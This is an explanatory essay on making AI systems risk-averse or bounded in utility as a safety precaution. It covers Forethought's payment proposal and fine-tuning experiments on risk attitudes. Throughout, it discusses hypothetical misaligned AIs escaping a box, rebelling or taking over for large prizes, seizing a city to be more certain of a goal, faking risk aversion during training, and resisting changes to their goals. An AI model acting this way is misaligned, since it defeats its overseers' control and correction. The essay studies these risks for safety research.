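An AI that values resources without limit might risk everything for a small chance of controlling the world, while one that would be nearly satisfied with a small share has much less to gain by trying. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to build systems that are easily satisfied or averse to risk, as a precaution in case the systems turn out to be misaligned (to have goals their developers did not want).

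### An early proposal

Carl Shulman proposed this in a 2011 conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. Anna Salamon presented their joint work in a talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. She imagines an AI confined to a box. It thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that its makers will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates instead, it is certain to get a reward.

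Salamon considers AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to a cap of n copies. If the reward for cooperating is enough to make all n, cooperating has a utility of n and trying to escape has an expected utility of 0.8n. An AI with a small enough cap would prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it. If the cap were as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI would take the 10% chance.

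If the cap is far larger than the universe can hold, the AI may care mostly about long shots, such as a 10^(−20) chance that undiscovered physics would allow 10^200 copies. The cap would then no longer make the AI easy to satisfy. Salamon thinks such an AI might still be fairly cautious about ordinary resources, because owning more of the universe would not improve its physics experiments in proportion.

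She also mentions two limits that later versions of the proposal share. The AI may doubt that people will keep their promise, and it has no reason to cooperate if it thinks an escape attempt is more likely to succeed than people are to pay.

### Forethought's version

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops the idea in much more detail. It recommends training AIs to approximate the utility function

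u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α determines how quickly utility approaches its ceiling of 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. It has the same shape as the earlier function 1 − 2^(−n). With α = 0.01, the value used in most of the examples, the distance to the ceiling halves about every $69.

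Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that failure would leave it with nothing. People offer it $394 to cooperate, and it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. If success is worth $1,000 trillion, the options compare as follows.

| | Expected wealth | Expected utility with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $201 | 0.50008 |
| Rebel | $500 trillion | 0.5 |

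An AI with linear utility would rebel unless people offered it more than about $980 trillion. The bounded AI would cooperate, and a larger prize for a successful rebellion would not change that, because success already has a utility of almost 1.

In general, if q is the chance of payment, r the chance of a successful rebellion and x the payment, the AI cooperates when q(1 − e^(−αx)) is greater than r. Whenever q is greater than r, a large enough payment will secure cooperation. If q rises to 90%, about $81 is enough. If q is no greater than r, no payment works. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain an AI nearly certain to succeed, but it hopes that people could pay earlier, weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help with safety research.

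The AI can also be too risk-averse. With α = 1, it would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of any payment, however large. There is more room for error in making the AI less risk-averse. With α = 0.000001, it is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment in the example rises to $3.94 million, which might still be an affordable amount to pay a superintelligent worker.

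### Objections to paying AIs

Forethought argues that an AI with diminishing returns from money would not necessarily stop working once it had some, because the small difference in utility between $1,000 and $1,001 only describes which gambles the AI would accept, not how hard it would work for the extra dollar. The AI also need not be cautious with other people's money. Investment funds pay traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund than they would with their own savings, and people could reward AIs in a similar way.

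Another worry is that a rival could outbid the AI's developers. But if the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay the $394, and at most a 50% chance that the rival will pay, the rival can't outbid them no matter how much it offers.

A more serious difficulty is that the function has no lower bound. With α = 0.01, a debt of $1,000 has a utility of about −22,000. An AI with no money would reject an offer of all the wealth in the universe if it carried a 1-in-20,000 chance of such a debt. Forethought acknowledges that its AIs would care a great deal about catastrophes, meaning outcomes with extremely low utility, and might take over or disobey to prevent them.

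Its answer is that these AIs would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one, and could use their payments to soften it. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of receiving and using its payment if a catastrophe happens. It would then obey an instruction that doubled the risk, because the chance of a catastrophe it could not soften would stay the same. With a 90% chance it would tolerate a tenfold increase, and with a 99.9% chance a thousandfold increase. Forethought admits that this does not solve the problem when the initial risk is tiny, and advises against giving such an AI the sole aim of maximising welfare.

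Critics also worry about losing useful warnings. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter argued that people would take a failed takeover more seriously than complicated evidence that an AI had produced in a laboratory as part of a deal. Forethought replied to a similar question that an AI showing compelling evidence of its own misalignment would have much the same effect without the damage. The commenter is probably right about public attention, but a failed takeover could do great harm.

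### Straining for certainty

An AI with a bounded utility function can still raise its expected utility by becoming more certain that it has reached the maximum. Suppose an AI's utility is min(n, 9), where n is the number of paperclips it has made. It is 99.9% sure that it has made nine, and assigns the remaining 0.1% to having made none. If it stops, its expected utility is 8.991. If it could turn a city into equipment for recounting the paperclips and become 99.9999% sure, its expected utility would be 8.999991. Nothing in its utility function counts against destroying the city, so it would go ahead.

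One reply is that drastic plans can fail. If seizing the city had a 1% chance of losing the paperclips, the plan's expected utility would be at most 8.91, and the AI would leave the city alone. An AI with linear utility might try even with only a 1% chance of success, because it values a city's worth of paperclips so much more than nine. Greater intelligence would make the takeover more likely to succeed, but it would also make the first count more reliable, so a smarter AI would not necessarily be more likely to try. However, the reply does not cover an AI that could seize the city at almost no risk, and Forethought's payments might not restrain that AI either.

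A ceiling on utility does not make an AI economical. Diminishing returns from resources could lead it to spend most of what it has on removing a tiny risk. A reader of Forethought's newsletter had suggested the opposite, that diminishing returns would stop AIs from using up the world's resources just to be sure. With α = 0.01, an AI with $10,000 would pay $9,000 to remove a 1-in-20,000 chance of losing everything, because money beyond the first $1,000 adds almost nothing to its utility. Forethought recommends paying AIs many times the minimum, which would give them more to spend this way, though the sums may be too small to do much harm.

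Other designs do not maximise. A satisficer stops at a threshold, though in the earlier game show it had a reason to become a maximiser. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions, so it is less likely to choose an extreme plan. In the newsletter discussion, Forethought replied that its own proposal is compatible with maximising expected utility, and that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

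Today's language models usually stop when a task looks finished. This is mildly reassuring, but it may reflect limits on how long they can work reliably, and it is weak evidence of what a more capable system with the same goals would do.

### Which AIs would keep the bound?

Forethought considers whether an AI might reason its way out of risk aversion. A CARA agent satisfies the standard axioms, so the usual trades that exploit inconsistent preferences would not work on it. It also rejects any series of independent gambles if it would reject each one separately, so treating its choice as one of many would not lead it to risk neutrality.

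The earlier proof about current-function evaluation gives a further reason for an AI that values outcomes only up to a ceiling to keep its utility function. Suppose the AI with the $394 offer could make its utility linear. Its successor would rebel, so by the AI's present function the change is worth 0.5, against 0.50008 for staying as it is and cooperating. The AI keeps its function, but only just. If it had a 90% chance of receiving $1,000, staying as it is would be worth almost 0.9. A believable payment therefore protects the bound for the same reason that it prevents rebellion. (It also gives the AI a reason to resist developers who want to remove the bound, unless they can offer it something worth more.)

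Bounded goals work as a safety design only if the AI's ultimate values are bounded. Forethought considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, without diminishing returns, and knows that each extra unit of resources makes one more paperclip. If it is rational, it will be risk-neutral about resources. Training it to be risk-averse must therefore change its values, its beliefs or its rationality. Forethought conjectures that its values would change, since false beliefs or irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training. If training instead gave it the false belief that money above a few hundred dollars was useless, it would lose its caution as soon as it learned the truth, even though its preferences had not changed.

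An AI trained with a bounded reward may have no bounded goal to preserve. During training, a program might score each task between 0 and 1 and adjust the AI to score higher. The score limits how much any one task counts in training, but the AI could come to value something other than the score. An essay on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog treats reward-seeking as one of many motivations a system might acquire. A system that got at most one point per task could still learn to want paperclips without limit, especially if its training included open-ended tasks.

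Even an AI that wants reward may have an unbounded utility function. If it values its total future reward without discounting, it would give up 1,000 certain points for a 1% chance of seizing the machine that issues them and collecting a billion. If it values the number in a register, like the chess robot, it has a reason to remove the software that keeps the number below 1. An AI that values only its reward on the current task, measured on the original scale, has a bounded goal. Forethought similarly warns against paying AIs only in points, since an AI could be risk-averse about points and still be willing to rebel for something else it values, such as paperclips.

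An AI that defers to preferences it expects to acquire is the least likely to behave as if it had a bound. Suppose it currently has the CARA function but gives a weight of one in a million to a linear function it expects to have after its next update. If both functions value the first dollar about equally, the linear one adds about 5 million to the expected value of rebelling in the $1,000 trillion example, while cooperating for $394 is worth about 0.5. The AI would therefore be ready to rebel even before the update, and people would again have to offer about $980 trillion to change its mind.

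### Experiments on risk attitudes

Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the caution it learns at low stakes has to carry over to very high stakes. This is hard to guarantee, because many different utility functions assign the same values to small prizes. A function could match Forethought's up to $100 and then increase linearly without limit. An AI with that function would pass every test with prizes of up to $100 and still rebel for a large enough prize.

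In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on low-stakes gambles and tested it at astronomically high stakes. Before this training, the model chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activations to 39%. The learned caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the effect also appeared in other small models. But Zhang and colleagues do not consider even the highest cooperation rate reliable enough for a failsafe.

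Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described the desired character instead of demonstrating the right choices. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse" and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as though those statements were always in view. The training prompts described open-ended situations and included no menus of numerical gambles. The models were then asked to choose between gambles such as an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, each with a $70,000 loss otherwise. With α = 0.01, the right answer is the smaller prize, because it has a lower chance of the loss.

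When Dhoot and colleagues reformatted the questions, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46–57% for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that offered a gamble only just worth taking. As a side effect, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Salamon had suggested deliberately building AIs too focused on the next moment to plan an escape.

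Thornley is an author of both experiments and the proposal they test, so independent replications would be valuable. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, a 2025 study, provides some separate evidence that training can shift a model's choices towards a target utility function. It found that instructions in the prompt largely failed to do so in new cases, whereas Dhoot and colleagues' models followed a prompted character well. The studies also reached different conclusions about which training method works best.

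In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a co-author was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training data, but thought the chances were somewhat better for earlier systems.

Without special training, many newer models are close to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing, and a sure amount that varied. GPT-4.1 was indifferent between the gamble and about 7.6 sure tokens, and GPT-5.6 between the gamble and about 9.5, which the researchers count as neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. These gambles can't show whether a model's utility is bounded, because they use even odds and small prizes. Mikaelson and colleagues also caution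 that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

None of these experiments tests a bounded goal under self-modification. The models answered questions about gambles but could not change their own preferences or choose a successor's. Dhoot and colleagues did ask their models questions meant to measure a survival instinct, which might be related to resisting change, but the results moved in different directions across the four models.

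Forethought expects some AIs to resist changes to their goals. An AI that already wanted vast resources and understood its training might pretend to be risk-averse until the training was over. Forethought hopes to instil risk aversion before an AI can do this. It cites a 2025 experiment in which a single pass over 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. This suggests that the behaviour is quick to teach, but it doesn't show that a model would choose to keep it. A more direct test would let a risk-averse model choose the training data for its successor, then check whether the successor was still risk-averse when the stakes were high.
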